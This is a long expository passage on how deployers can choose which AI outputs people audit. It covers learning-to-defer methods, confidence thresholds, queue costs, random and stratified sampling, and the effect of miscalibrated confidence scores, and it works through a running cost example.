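Their method trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, which matters when the classifier is too simple to do well everywhere. In their illustration, the data contain two groups, the expert handles the larger one perfectly, and the classifier can draw only a straight line. A line fitted to both groups may classify neither well, but if the expert will take the larger group, the line can be fitted to the smaller one alone. Okati and colleagues prove more generally that a model trained to handle every case alone is usually not the best one to pair with people.

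A company that buys access to a finished language model can't retrain it in this way. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) distinguishes joint training from a two-stage approach, which keeps the predictor fixed and learns only when to defer. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe a simple two-stage method. For each past case, the deployer records 1 if only the second judge was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 otherwise. The deployer then trains a small model to predict this number. The number's average over a group of cases is the gain in accuracy from passing those cases on, which would be 0.135 for group C of the running example.

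Consistency is a weaker guarantee than it may appear, because real training uses limited data and a limited class of models. Mao reports that Mozannar and others showed in 2023 that training with the 2020 surrogate loss can fail to find a rule that makes no mistakes, even if the class of models contains one. Mao's thesis develops two-stage losses that avoid this failure when the cost of deferral is constant.

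With several auditors, the rule can also determine who gets each case. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests this on small photographs labeled by real people, whom it sorts into three groups of "experts". A learned rule was more accurate than a policy that kept the classifier's answer when its confidence was at least 50% and otherwise chose an expert at random. The learned rule also sent cases to more accurate experts, so the result doesn't show that confidence was a bad way to select the cases.

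### When confidence alone is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues give a condition under which a deployer can ignore the second judge and pass on the least confident cases. Confidence here means the true probability $q_M(x)$. The confidence ranking achieves the best possible accuracy for every share of deferred cases if, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$q_M(x) \le q_M(x') \iff q_M(x) - q_A(x) \le q_M(x') - q_A(x').$$

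The model's chance of being right and its advantage over the second judge must rank the cases in the same order. They do if the second judge is equally reliable on every case, or if the second judge's accuracy falls more slowly than the model's as cases get harder. In the running example, the model's accuracy drops by 35 percentage points from C to D, while accuracy after an audit drops by 38.5 points, which is just enough to reverse the order.

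The order reverses only if auditors perform much better in C than in D. Auditors correct 90% of the errors in C, but errors are 3.3 times as common in D, so D should come first unless auditors correct less than 27% of its errors. A small difference in performance is enough when the groups have similar error probabilities. If D's error probability were 18%, C should come first if auditors corrected less than 75% of D's errors.

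Jitkrittum and colleagues produced such reversals with pairs of image classifiers, a small one that answers first and a larger one that takes the deferred cases. In one experiment, they trained the larger classifier on all the dog images in a standard collection and a varying share of the other images. When it was trained on all the other images, it was a good generalist, and considering its confidence as well as the first model's improved accuracy little. When it was trained on only 4% or 2% of them, the rule based on the first model's confidence kept sending it non-dog pictures it could not identify, and a rule that compared the two models' confidence was clearly more accurate. A company would make the same mistake if it sent its model's least confident chemistry answers to an auditor who doesn't know chemistry.

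Noisy labels caused a different failure. The researchers assigned random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 classes, so neither model could do better than chance on them. The first model had low confidence in these images, so the confidence rule used much of its budget to send the second model cases that it couldn't get right either. Rules trained on both models' past answers didn't send such cases on, and they achieved higher accuracy over a large range of budgets. For human auditors, the equivalent is a question that nobody can settle from the available documents. The confidence rule also did worse under distribution shift, when the cases in use differed from those in training.

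These experiments show that the failures can happen, but the second judge was always another model, and the researchers deliberately built in the weaknesses. With an ordinary, stronger second model, it was hard to improve on using confidence to decide which outputs to defer.

A second judge can also be worse than the first overall. *System Switch* (2026) studies fast models that choose commands in a game and can pass decisions to a slower reasoning model. One fast model's accuracy rose from 56% to 75% when it passed on the 30% of decisions in which it was least confident. The reasoning model alone reached 69%, and the margin of error on the combined figure (63% to 82%) is too wide to show that the combination is better than the reasoning model alone. Another fast model was already more accurate than the reasoning model. Passing on its least confident decisions reduced accuracy less than passing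 on random ones, but no amount of deferral raised accuracy above what the fast model achieved alone. A company whose model outperforms its auditors is in the same position, unless the auditors can see the model's answer and know when to keep it.

### Errors that auditors can repair

The most direct test of the second view on text uses answers to questions about documents. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank each answer by

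$$\text{review value} = \frac{\text{risk} \times \text{repairability} \times \text{severity}}{\text{cost of the audit}}.$$

Risk is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong. Repairability is high if the evidence contains the correct information and it is clear what the auditor should change. A wrong number scores 1 if the auditor can look up the correct one in a table. A claim that goes further than its source scores 0.09, because the source may show that the claim goes too far without showing how to reword it.

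Their test set contains 720 answers based on public financial reports and scientific claims. Half are wrong, with errors the researchers introduced on purpose. With a budget of 20%, auditors can check 144 answers, so at least 60% of the 360 wrong answers must go unaudited. Ranking by risk left 60.5% of them unaudited and ranking by review value left 60.0%, so nearly every audited answer was wrong under both rankings.

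A fixed rule determined which errors could be repaired from the evidence. By that rule, the risk ranking selected about 43 repairable errors and the value ranking about 102. After repair, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained exposed under the risk ranking and 71.6% under the value ranking. Random selection would have left 91.1% exposed.

| Type of error | Assumed repairability | Assumed severity | Left unaudited by the value ranking | Repairable under the fixed rule |
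| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 7% | 60 of 60 |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 50% | 60 of 60 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 78% | 32 of 60 |
| Conclusion that doesn't match the evidence | 0.20 | 3 | 63% | 0 of 120 |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 100% | 0 of 60 |

The improvement came from checking wrong numbers and neglecting overstated claims. Overstated claims count as more severe, so the severity-weighted share of wrong answers that went unaudited rose from 55% under the risk ranking to 67% under the value ranking.

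To check that the value ranking had not simply used better risk estimates, Park and colleagues used the same risk scores throughout and varied only the multiplier. Ranking by risk alone left 76.7% of wrong answers exposed after repair. Multiplying risk by repairability reduced this to 60.0%, the lowest possible figure, and multiplying by severity as well raised it to 66.7%. In a smaller test on 200 answers, with a language model estimating the risk, multiplying by repairability reduced exposure from 75% to 64%.

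No person audited or repaired anything to produce these results. The researchers set the repairability scores by hand for each type of error, and the rule that decides which repairs succeed also depends largely on the type. The scores used in the value ranking therefore already help predict which repairs the test will count as successful. When the researchers raised both components of repairability by 0.2 for every type, the value ranking lost its advantage, with 88.8% of wrong answers exposed under it and 88.1% under the risk ranking. With random changes of up to 0.3, the value ranking still did better 84.3% of the time.

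The measure also leaves out the benefit of stopping a wrong answer that the auditor can't repair. An auditor who finds an overstated claim before release can often withhold it, which may prevent most of the harm. If withholding were as good as repairing, the two rankings would be practically tied, since auditing by either one caught almost as many errors as the budget allowed. Repairability matters most when the user needs a correct answer or when the audit happens after release.

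The formula also divides by the cost of an audit, although Park and colleagues set this cost to the same value for every answer in the main test. If auditors' time is the limit, the deployer should rank outputs by value per minute. Suppose an audit takes 5 minutes in C and 10 in D. The company then prevents $2.70 of losses per minute in C and $1 in D, which strengthens the case for C. This ranking can be slightly suboptimal near the end of the workday, when the next audit on the list is too long but a shorter one would fit.

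### Queues and limited capacity

When auditors are busy, each further audit has a cost beyond their wages because it displaces or delays another. If the company in the example can do only 500 audits a day, an audit in D replaces one in C that is worth $13.50. The real cost of auditing the D output is therefore $13.50 rather than $5, and the audit would bring only $10.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate this price for a queue. Queries arrive one at a time, and for each one the system sees how confident the language model is. It either releases the answer or puts the query in line for an expert, and every waiting query adds a cost in each round. With $b$ queries already waiting, the best policy defers a query at confidence level $j$ when

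$$c_E\,(1 - q_j) > M(b).$$

Here $q_j$ is the model's accuracy at that level. The marginal cost of deferral, $M(b)$, is the price of the review plus the expected future cost of making the queue longer. $M(b)$ also depends on how much time is left.

In the experiments, an error adds 1 to the total loss, a review adds 0.25, and each round of waiting adds 0.03 per query. The expert has a 35% chance of finishing a review each round. If waiting added no loss, deferral would be worthwhile at error probabilities above 25%. With the loss from waiting included, and if no more queries arrived, the cutoff would be about 31% for an empty queue, 65% with four queries waiting and 91% with seven. A deployer who kept the cutoff at 31% would keep adding queries when the queue was already too long.

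The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level, but it receives a verdict on an answer only if it defers the query and the expert reviews it. If the first few answers reviewed at some level happen to be correct, a simple learning rule can stop deferring queries from that level and never receive the verdicts that would correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so the system defers more often at levels where it has few verdicts.

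Their model assumes that experts are always right and that every review takes the same time on average. For any given queue length, it therefore selects queries by the AI system's accuracy alone, as Chow's rule does. It adds a cost of rejection that changes with the workload. A deployer could combine the two ideas by putting the value of an audit on the left-hand side of the inequality, but would then need to know how well the experts perform.

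### The data that the richer rule needs

Advocates of a confidence threshold can accept the mathematics of the second view and still object that deployers rarely have the data to apply it. A model can give a confidence score with every output, but its developer can't tell a deployer how likely its auditors are to correct a wrong output. Mozannar and Sontag's method needs the correct answer and the person's answer for every training case. Okati and colleagues know neither for new cases, so they have to train an additional model to imitate the optimal policy.

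Collecting the training data can use up the expert attention that the rule is meant to save. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard training with several experts queries every expert on every training case. The paper's method queries at most one expert per case and concentrates on cases where the deferral rules still under consideration disagree. It matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries. But it assumes that the correct answers are already known, and for long or open-ended outputs these often take the most work to obtain.

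Auditors' mistakes are especially hard to count because an error that an auditor misses looks like a correct output in the company's records. To learn that auditors correct only 20% of the errors in D, the company needs a more reliable reviewer to check outputs that the auditors have already approved. Even then, if auditors had corrected 20 of 100 known errors, the 95% confidence interval for their correction rate would be roughly 13% to 29%. That range includes 27%, the rate at which C and D are equally worth auditing, so the company still couldn't be sure which should come first.

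Acting on a wrong estimate could lose far more corrections than the better order would gain. If the company moved all 500 audits to C, but auditors actually corrected 90% of the errors in both groups, they would correct 67.5 errors a day instead of 130.5. That is 63 fewer corrections a day, compared with 7 more if the estimate is right.

Some gaps in the data would remain however much the company collected. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deferral rule is optimal only if it can distinguish the cases where the person is better from those where the model is. That may be impossible if the person relies on information the system doesn't have. Suppose the model answers a certain kind of question correctly 80% of the time. Auditors are right 95% of the time when they happen to know the customer and 55% of the time when they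 don't. If they know the customer in half of the cases, the system has only their 75% average to go on, so it keeps every case, although an audit would have raised accuracy by 15 percentage points in half of them. Such private knowledge is often the reason for asking a person. Nalisnick and colleagues observe that if the rule could predict everything the person knows, the person might no longer be needed.

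Confidence is also a reasonable fallback when the auditor's errors are unknown or hard to predict. In Raghu and colleagues' study, the classifier's uncertainty alone, without any data on the doctors, was enough to improve on both the doctors and the classifier. It identified 35% of the images on which the classifier made no errors, and ranking images by the predicted difference between the doctors' and the classifier's errors extended this set to 44% of the images. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that when the second judge's errors are hard to predict, a learned rule tends to reduce to the confidence rule. When those errors are only partly predictable, the learned rule can do worse than the confidence rule, as when a small network learned patterns in its training cases that did not hold for new ones.

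These objections count most against rules that predict the auditor's performance on each individual output. The company in the example needs only two correction rates, one for C and one for D. The outputs in D contain 100 errors a day, so four days of them would provide 400 known errors and narrow the interval for D's correction rate to roughly 16% to 24%. If a reliable second check cost $20, checking those 800 outputs would cost $16,000. The better order would recover that in about 23 days at $700 a day. Until the company has these figures, it has good reason to start with D. Outputs in D are 3.3 times as likely to be wrong as those in C, so D should come first unless auditors are much worse at correcting its errors.

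## The case for auditing part of the outputs at random

Both views so far assume that the company in the running example knows the error rates. In practice it would have to learn them from audits, and auditing only groups C and D would not reveal the error rates in A and B. The third view is that the company should therefore choose some outputs for audit at random, either with equal probability across all outputs or with a known probability in each confidence band. Suppose again that auditors find and correct every error.

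### What targeted audits leave unknown

If the company follows Chow's rule and audits all of C and D, it finds 220 errors in 1,000 audits, an error rate of 22%. The true rate for all outputs is 4%, but the company's records are consistent with any rate from 2.2%, if the 9,000 unaudited outputs are all correct, to 92.2%, if they are all wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds of this kind and distinguishes them from confidence intervals. More targeted audits would not narrow these bounds much, because the uncertainty comes from outputs that nobody checks.

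Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which whether anyone learns an outcome depends on an earlier decision. For example, a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the machine-learning version to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and others. Medical researchers have known a closely related problem as verification bias since at least 1983. It arises when only the patients whom doctors select for a definitive test get a definite diagnosis.

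The company therefore can't check whether its confidence threshold is in the right place. If the error probability in group B rose from 4% to 8%, each audit there would cost $5 and prevent an average of $8 in losses, so the company should start auditing B. It would lose $9,000 a day if it didn't. But the audit results from C and D wouldn't change, so the company's records wouldn't show the increase in B.

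Auditors would catch the opposite mistake themselves. If outputs in D improved until only 2% were wrong, they would notice within days that they were wasting their time there. Targeted audits can therefore reveal that a threshold sends too many outputs to audit, but not that it sends too few. Customer complaints may reveal some of the errors that targeted audits miss, if customers notice those errors and report them.

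### Weighting each audit by its probability

The company can estimate the overall error rate without bias if it gives every output a known, nonzero chance of an audit. An output with a 1 in 60 chance then represents 60 outputs, so an error in it counts as 60 errors. This method is called inverse-probability weighting. With $N$ outputs, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{audited}} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i},$$

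where $\pi_i$ is the probability of auditing output $i$, and $e_i$ is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is correct. A wrong output enters the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and adds $1/\pi_i$ when it does, so on average it adds exactly 1. The argument doesn't require the confidence scores to be accurate.

Suppose the company divides 500 audits as follows:

| Group | Chance of an audit | Audits | Errors found (average) | Weight | Estimated errors |
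| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 in 120 | 50 | 0.5 | 120 | 60 |
| B | 1 in 60 | 50 | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| C | 1 in 4 | 200 | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| D | 1 | 200 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The auditors find errors in 26.5% of the outputs they check, but the weighted total is 400 errors in 10,000 outputs, which is the correct rate of 4%. A single day's estimate is rough because each error found in group A adds 1.2 percentage points to it. Its standard error (the typical distance from the true value) is also about 1.2 points. Averaging over 25 days reduces the standard error to about 0.24 points if the error rates stay the same.

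Very small audit probabilities make such estimates unstable. If a model claims to be 99.9% sure of an answer and the company audits such answers one time in a thousand, a single error counts as a thousand. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, examine this problem for an estimator that also uses predictions. It starts from a model's prediction for every case and uses the audited cases to correct the average:

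$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_i + (e_i - f_i)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right]$$

Here $f_i$ is the predicted value, such as an error probability, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if a person checks the case. The estimate varies less when the predictions are good, because they need only small corrections. Bad predictions make it noisier but don't bias it. The best audit probabilities are proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error. Nobody knows that size in advance, so an auditor might use the model's stated uncertainty instead.

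Li and colleagues tested sampling by stated confidence on text that GPT-4o had labeled for political leaning, politeness and misinformation. It often gave wide confidence intervals, because the model was overconfident and some audit probabilities were tiny. To fix this, they moved the probabilities part of the way towards equal, by an amount estimated from an initial batch of human labels. The adjusted method was essentially never worse than sampling by confidence or uniformly. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a simpler safeguard, which mixes sampling by predicted error with 10% uniform sampling.

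### How many audits a low error rate requires

If the true error rate is $q$, the chance that $n$ random audits find no error is $(1-q)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $q$, the company needs this chance to be at most 5%:

$$(1-q)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

For an error rate of 1%, that means 299 audits without an error. This number hardly depends on how many outputs the system produces, so a large deployment can audit a smaller share of its outputs.

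*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies this rule to claims that AI work no longer needs review. In its data, 140 briefs contained no errors, which puts the error rate below 2.1%. That limit is optimistic because the briefs were based on only 20 sets of documents and so were not fully independent.

Much smaller samples are common. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes how experts checked data that a language model had extracted from clinical trial documents. They reviewed the 40 items with the lowest confidence and confirmed 35, then reviewed 24 others chosen at random and confirmed all of them. The paper cites both results as evidence that the data are about as accurate as fully manual work by two people. But 24 audits without an error are compatible with an error rate of almost 12% among the remaining items.

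In the running example, 300 random audits of groups A and B cost $1,500. They catch about 6 errors, which saves $600, so the net cost is $900. If the company can afford only 500 audits a day and diverts these 300 from group C, it gains 6 corrections but gives up 45, a net loss of 39 corrections, or $3,900, a day.

The company would almost certainly not get its clean sample either. The true error rate in A and B together is 2%, so the chance of finding no errors in 300 audits is about 0.2%. If the auditors found 6 errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. Even a system with an error rate of 0.1% would fail the test about one time in four. Three hundred audits is therefore the minimum, and a company that wants a good chance of passing needs a sample large enough that it can pass even with a few errors.

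The company doesn't have to do all these audits in one day. Thirty a day for ten days would cost $150 a day and give the same information about the average over that period, but the company would take longer to notice a change.

### Dividing audits among confidence bands

If the company samples separately from each confidence band, or stratum, it can prevent a random sample from containing too many outputs from one band by chance. It estimates the error rate in each band and weights the results by the bands' shares of all outputs. With $W_j$ as the share of band $j$, $S_j$ as the standard deviation of correctness within it and $n_j$ as its number of audits, the variance of the estimate is approximately

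$$\sum_j \frac{W_j^2 S_j^2}{n_j}, \qquad S_j = \sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}.$$

One more audit in band $j$ reduces this sum by about $W_j^2S_j^2/n_j^2$. The best division of audits makes that reduction equal in all bands, so $n_j$ must be proportional to $W_jS_j$, the band's size times its standard deviation. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. For 500 audits in the example, it assigns 190 to A, 187 to B, 91 to C and 32 to D. Band B is half the size of A but gets almost as many audits because its outputs vary more.

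Choi and colleagues tested such designs using language models' self-reported confidence. They asked ten models 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and eight models 1,000 questions with images from MMMU-Pro. Each model gave an answer, a short justification and a probability from 1 to 100 that the answer was correct. The researchers sorted the answers into up to five bands of stated confidence. Because they had the answer key, they simulated an audit by revealing the verdicts for only a sample of the answers, and they repeated this 5,000 times for each design and budget.

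GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and the estimates showed almost no bias. With 200 audits, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when each band got the same number, 2.46 when audits were proportional to band size, and 2.41 under Neyman allocation. Equal allocation did badly because most answers were in one or two bands, which got too few audits. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of audits, equal allocation would need about 3.4 times as many audits as proportional allocation for the same precision.

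The saving over using no bands is smaller. Choi and colleagues don't report it, but a simple random sample of 200 answers would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. Proportional allocation could match that with about a fifth fewer audits. Neyman allocation saves only another 4% or so, and the figure of 2.41 assumes the auditors already know how much correctness varies in each band. Choi and colleagues also describe a two-stage version that estimates this variation from about ten audits per band before allocating the rest.

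They considered replacing most of the human audits with a second model as a judge, using human labels only to measure the judge's mistakes. Even in an idealised calculation, this saved human labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro. Many judges agreed with the answer key most of the time but accepted too many wrong answers.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, likewise recommend proportional allocation as a starting point. They used scores from automatic judges to guide which outputs people labelled. On comparisons of which response people prefer, sampling without score bands gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than proportional sampling within ten bands. They then gave more labels to bands where the judges' scores indicated more uncertainty. Across 19 question-answering systems, the change in squared error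 ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, scores in the highest band were close to 1, so the rule cut that band's labels from 25 to 5, but people judged only 77% of its answers to be supported by their sources.

This is a milder form of the weakness of a confidence threshold, since confident errors lead to fewer audits where the company needs them. Proportional allocation avoids this problem with little loss of precision. A company can move towards Neyman allocation once it has its own error rates for each band.

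### Guarantees that hold whenever the audit stops

A company that audits every day will look at the results every day and may want to stop as soon as they seem clear. Ordinary tests don't allow this because they assume a fixed sample size. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) notes that repeating such a test as labels arrive, and stopping at the first alarm, raises the rate of false alarms.

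*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a method called testing by betting. Suppose an auditor is testing the claim that at least 90% of outputs are correct in every group that makes up 5% or more of the total. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that accuracy is only 70%. After each audit, the auditor multiplies the money by the probability of the verdict at 70% accuracy divided by its probability at 90%. An error therefore triples the money (0.3/0.1), and a correct output reduces it by about 22% (0.7/0.9).

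If accuracy is exactly 90%, the bet is fair, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.7/0.9 = 1. If accuracy is higher, the auditor loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore reject the claim when the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, however often anyone looks at the results. Four errors in nine audits would be enough, bringing the money to about $23.

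The auditor may also use earlier verdicts to decide which group to examine next, provided each output is drawn at random from the chosen group. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, an auditor who knew which group was weak needed about 15 to 25 audits. They also tested a system that extracts information about patients' living conditions from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. Their adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and usually needed fewer audits than methods with a fixed sampling plan.

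But this test can only show that a weak group exists. Because the auditor searches for difficult cases, the results don't give an average error rate. Passing the audit is also poor evidence if the auditor searches badly. In the simulations, fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a weak group.

To estimate the average with the same freedom to stop, the company needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with, say, 95% probability. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, construct one for the share of a company's reported revenue that is misstated. The auditor bets against every possible value of that share at once and discards a value when the bet against it reaches $20. The remaining values form the interval, and the audit can stop once the interval is narrow enough.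 An AI system's scores can guide the sampling as long as the probabilities are known, and if the scores are uninformative, the method gradually stops using them. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops such intervals for outputs that a language model has already judged. The decision to send each output to a human auditor is random, and the long-run share of outputs sent is limited.

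### Catching errors and measuring them

The audits that catch the most errors are poor for measuring the error rate, and vice versa. Measuring the rate accurately requires many audits in large groups of mostly correct outputs, because a small mistake in estimating such a group's error rate changes the estimated total considerably. The table compares ways to allocate 500 audits in the running example.

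| Design | Errors caught a day | Standard error of one day's estimate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least confident first | 145 | no estimate |
| Simple random sample | 20 | 0.85 |
| Proportional to group size | 20 | 0.79 |
| Neyman allocation | 39 | 0.68 |
| Mixed, as in the weighting example | 132.5 | 1.2 |

The US tax agency, the IRS, uses separate audits for the two aims. It audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax people underpay, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). Other audits target the returns most likely to yield money.

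Supporters of a confidence threshold reply that random audits mostly inspect correct outputs. In groups A and B, 98 of every 100 would be correct, so each $5 audit would prevent only $2 of losses on average. Critics of the IRS similarly complain that random audits burden people who have paid what they owe. In Henderson and colleagues' simulations, 53% of random audits found less than $200 of underpaid tax, compared with 37% of audits chosen by predicted underpayment. A company could also measure the system's error rates once, on a test set with known answers, and use them to set the threshold. This works as long as the outputs in use resemble the test set.

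The objection is sound against auditing only at random, but it is much weaker against a mixed design, which directs most audits to likely errors and a few to everything else. In the example, the mixed design uses 100 of the 500 audits for groups A and B. It catches 12.5 fewer errors a day than auditing the least confident outputs first, and missing those errors costs $1,250.

Henderson and colleagues tested a mixed design on real tax data from 2006 to 2014, selecting 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. The design grouped returns by predicted underpayment and gave every group some chance of an audit, with a higher chance for riskier groups.

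| Method | Tax recovered | Average error of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mixed | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The mixed design recovered 95% as much money as the purely targeted one and removed nearly all the bias. But its estimates varied about twice as much as those from a random sample, so a single year's figure could be far off. Another setting reduced the standard deviation to 24.5% and still recovered $40.5 million.

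A mixed design can also catch errors that the score misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in the main US food-benefit programme. When the AI system flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 25.

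If the company can buy more audits, it can keep auditing all of C and D and add 50 random audits a day in each of A and B. The random audits would cost $500 a day and prevent $250 of losses. Auditing some of these outputs after release would avoid delay but prevent less of the loss. Random audits may also deter a model from overstating its confidence, but here they mainly protect against a misplaced threshold. If the error probability in B doubled to 8%, ten days of audits there would find about 40 errors in 500 outputs. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 6% to 11%, entirely above the 5% cutoff, so the company would know that it should audit B. The net cost of $250 a day is about $91,000 a year, which the company would recover if it discovered such a change just over ten days sooner.

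## What miscalibration does to the optimal threshold

Chow's rule compares an output's error probability with a cost ratio, but a deployer has only a confidence score. The company in the running example could subtract each score from 100% to get a reported error probability, and audit every output where it exceeds 5%. If the reported probabilities are wrong, the cost ranges from nothing to thousands of dollars a day, depending on whether the scores are all too confident by the same factor, rank outputs in the wrong order, or give the same value to outputs with very different risks. We assume throughout that auditors find and correct every error.

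### Scores that are all too confident

Suppose the reported error probabilities are a quarter of the true ones.

| Group | True error probability | Reported error probability | Decision at a 5% cutoff | Best decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1% | 0.25% | release | release |
| B | 4% | 1% | release | release |
| C | 15% | 3.75% | release | audit |
| D | 50% | 12.5% | audit | audit |

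The company now audits only group D. It releases 300 errors a day, and its total cost rises from $23,000 to $31,000. The extra $8,000 comes entirely from group C, where the company saves $5 on each of 800 audits but takes on the $15 loss that each audit would have prevented.

With a budget of 500 audits, auditors still catch 145 errors, because dividing every probability by four doesn't change their order. The score is still proper in Franc and colleagues' sense.

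Under the cost threshold, miscalibration does harm only if it moves a group across the cutoff. If the reported probabilities were half the true ones, group C would fall to 7.5%, which is above the cutoff, and the company would still audit the right outputs. If they were 1.3 times the true ones, group B would rise from 4% to 5.2%, and auditing it would lose the company $3,000 a day. Yet the expected calibration error is 2 percentage points in the harmless case and only 1.2 points in the costly one, so a deployer can't tell from the calibration error alone how much money miscalibration is costing.

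### Scores in the wrong order

Uneven overconfidence also harms a budget cutoff. Suppose half of the outputs in each group are answers about billing and half about shipping. The reported error probabilities are a quarter of the true ones for billing but correct for shipping. A shipping answer in C then has a reported error probability of 15%, while a billing answer in D has one of 12.5%, even though its true error probability is 50%.

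With 500 audits, the company checks the 100 shipping answers in D and the 400 in C but none of the billing answers in D, so it catches 110 errors instead of 145. With the 5% threshold, it audits all of D but only the shipping half of C, at a total cost of $27,000. No single cutoff brings the cost back to $23,000, because the company would have to audit billing answers with a reported probability of 3.75% while releasing shipping answers with one of 4%. Its best option is to lower the cutoff to between 1% and 3.75%, which selects all of C but also the shipping half of B and costs $24,500.

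In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto consider a classifier choosing between two overlapping classes. In the overlap, its estimated probabilities are too high for one class and too low for the other. With a single confidence threshold, it accepts some cases from the overrated class that it should reject, and rejects some from the underrated class that it should accept. Moving the threshold in either direction reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so no single threshold gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections.

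Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each class the classifier can predict, with a stricter one for the overrated class. In the running example, the equivalent is a cutoff of 1.25% for billing and 5% for shipping, which restores the right audits and brings the cost back to $23,000.

Fumera and colleagues report a proof that, for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds achieves at least the accuracy of Chow's rule. This guarantee is weak because equal thresholds for all classes reproduce Chow's rule, so a deployer benefits only by finding better thresholds. The researchers look for them with a step-by-step search that may miss the best combination. They start with no rejections, try raising each threshold in small steps, and keep the change that adds the most accuracy for each additional rejection. They stop when no change helps or the rejection rate reaches its limit.

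They tried this on remote-sensing images of English farmland, where a classifier had to assign each of 5,820 test pixels to one of five types, such as potatoes or bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at rejection rates up to 20%, both for a neural network and for a simpler method that compares each pixel with similar pixels whose type is known. But the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit chance patterns in the test set more closely than one can, so the measured benefit is probably too large.

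A deployer can check for a badly wrong confidence ranking by looking for "inversion zones" in past outputs with known verdicts. An inversion zone is a range of confidence in which outputs are more accurate, on average, than all those with higher confidence. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that accuracy among the released outputs never falls as the confidence cutoff rises if and only if there are no such zones.

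The check misses milder faults. In the billing and shipping example, accuracy among released outputs rises each time the company raises the confidence cutoff, because the large and mostly correct group A dominates the average. There is no inversion zone, but the company still makes 35 fewer corrections a day than it would with a better ranking.

### Different risks behind one score

Calibrated scores can also hide errors. Suppose all 60 errors in group A occur in the 100 of its 6,000 outputs that are about a newly launched product, so 60% of those 100 outputs are wrong. If the score assigns all of group A an error probability of 1%, it is perfectly calibrated, since 1% of the outputs with that score are wrong.

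If the company knew which outputs these were, auditing them would cost $500 a day and prevent $6,000 of losses, reducing the total daily cost from $23,000 to $17,500. A budget of 500 audits would cover these 100 outputs, all of D, and 200 from C, and would catch 190 errors instead of 145. The loss from giving one score to outputs with different error probabilities is called grouping loss.

The next table compares what the company achieves with each faulty score and what it could achieve if it knew the true probabilities.

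| Fault | Cost with a 5% threshold | Lowest possible cost | Errors caught with 500 audits | Most that 500 audits could catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $23,000 | $23,000 | 145 | 145 |
| Uniform overconfidence | $31,000 | $23,000 | 145 | 145 |
| Wrong order | $27,000 | $23,000 | 110 | 145 |
| Grouping loss | $23,000 | $17,500 | 145 | 190 |

Comparing scores with error rates would never reveal the grouping loss in A, but random audits could, though only if auditors recorded what each answer was about. At 50 audits a day in group A, they would see about 17 answers on the new product in 20 days and find 10 of them wrong, with no errors elsewhere in the group.

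### The gap to a perfect ranking

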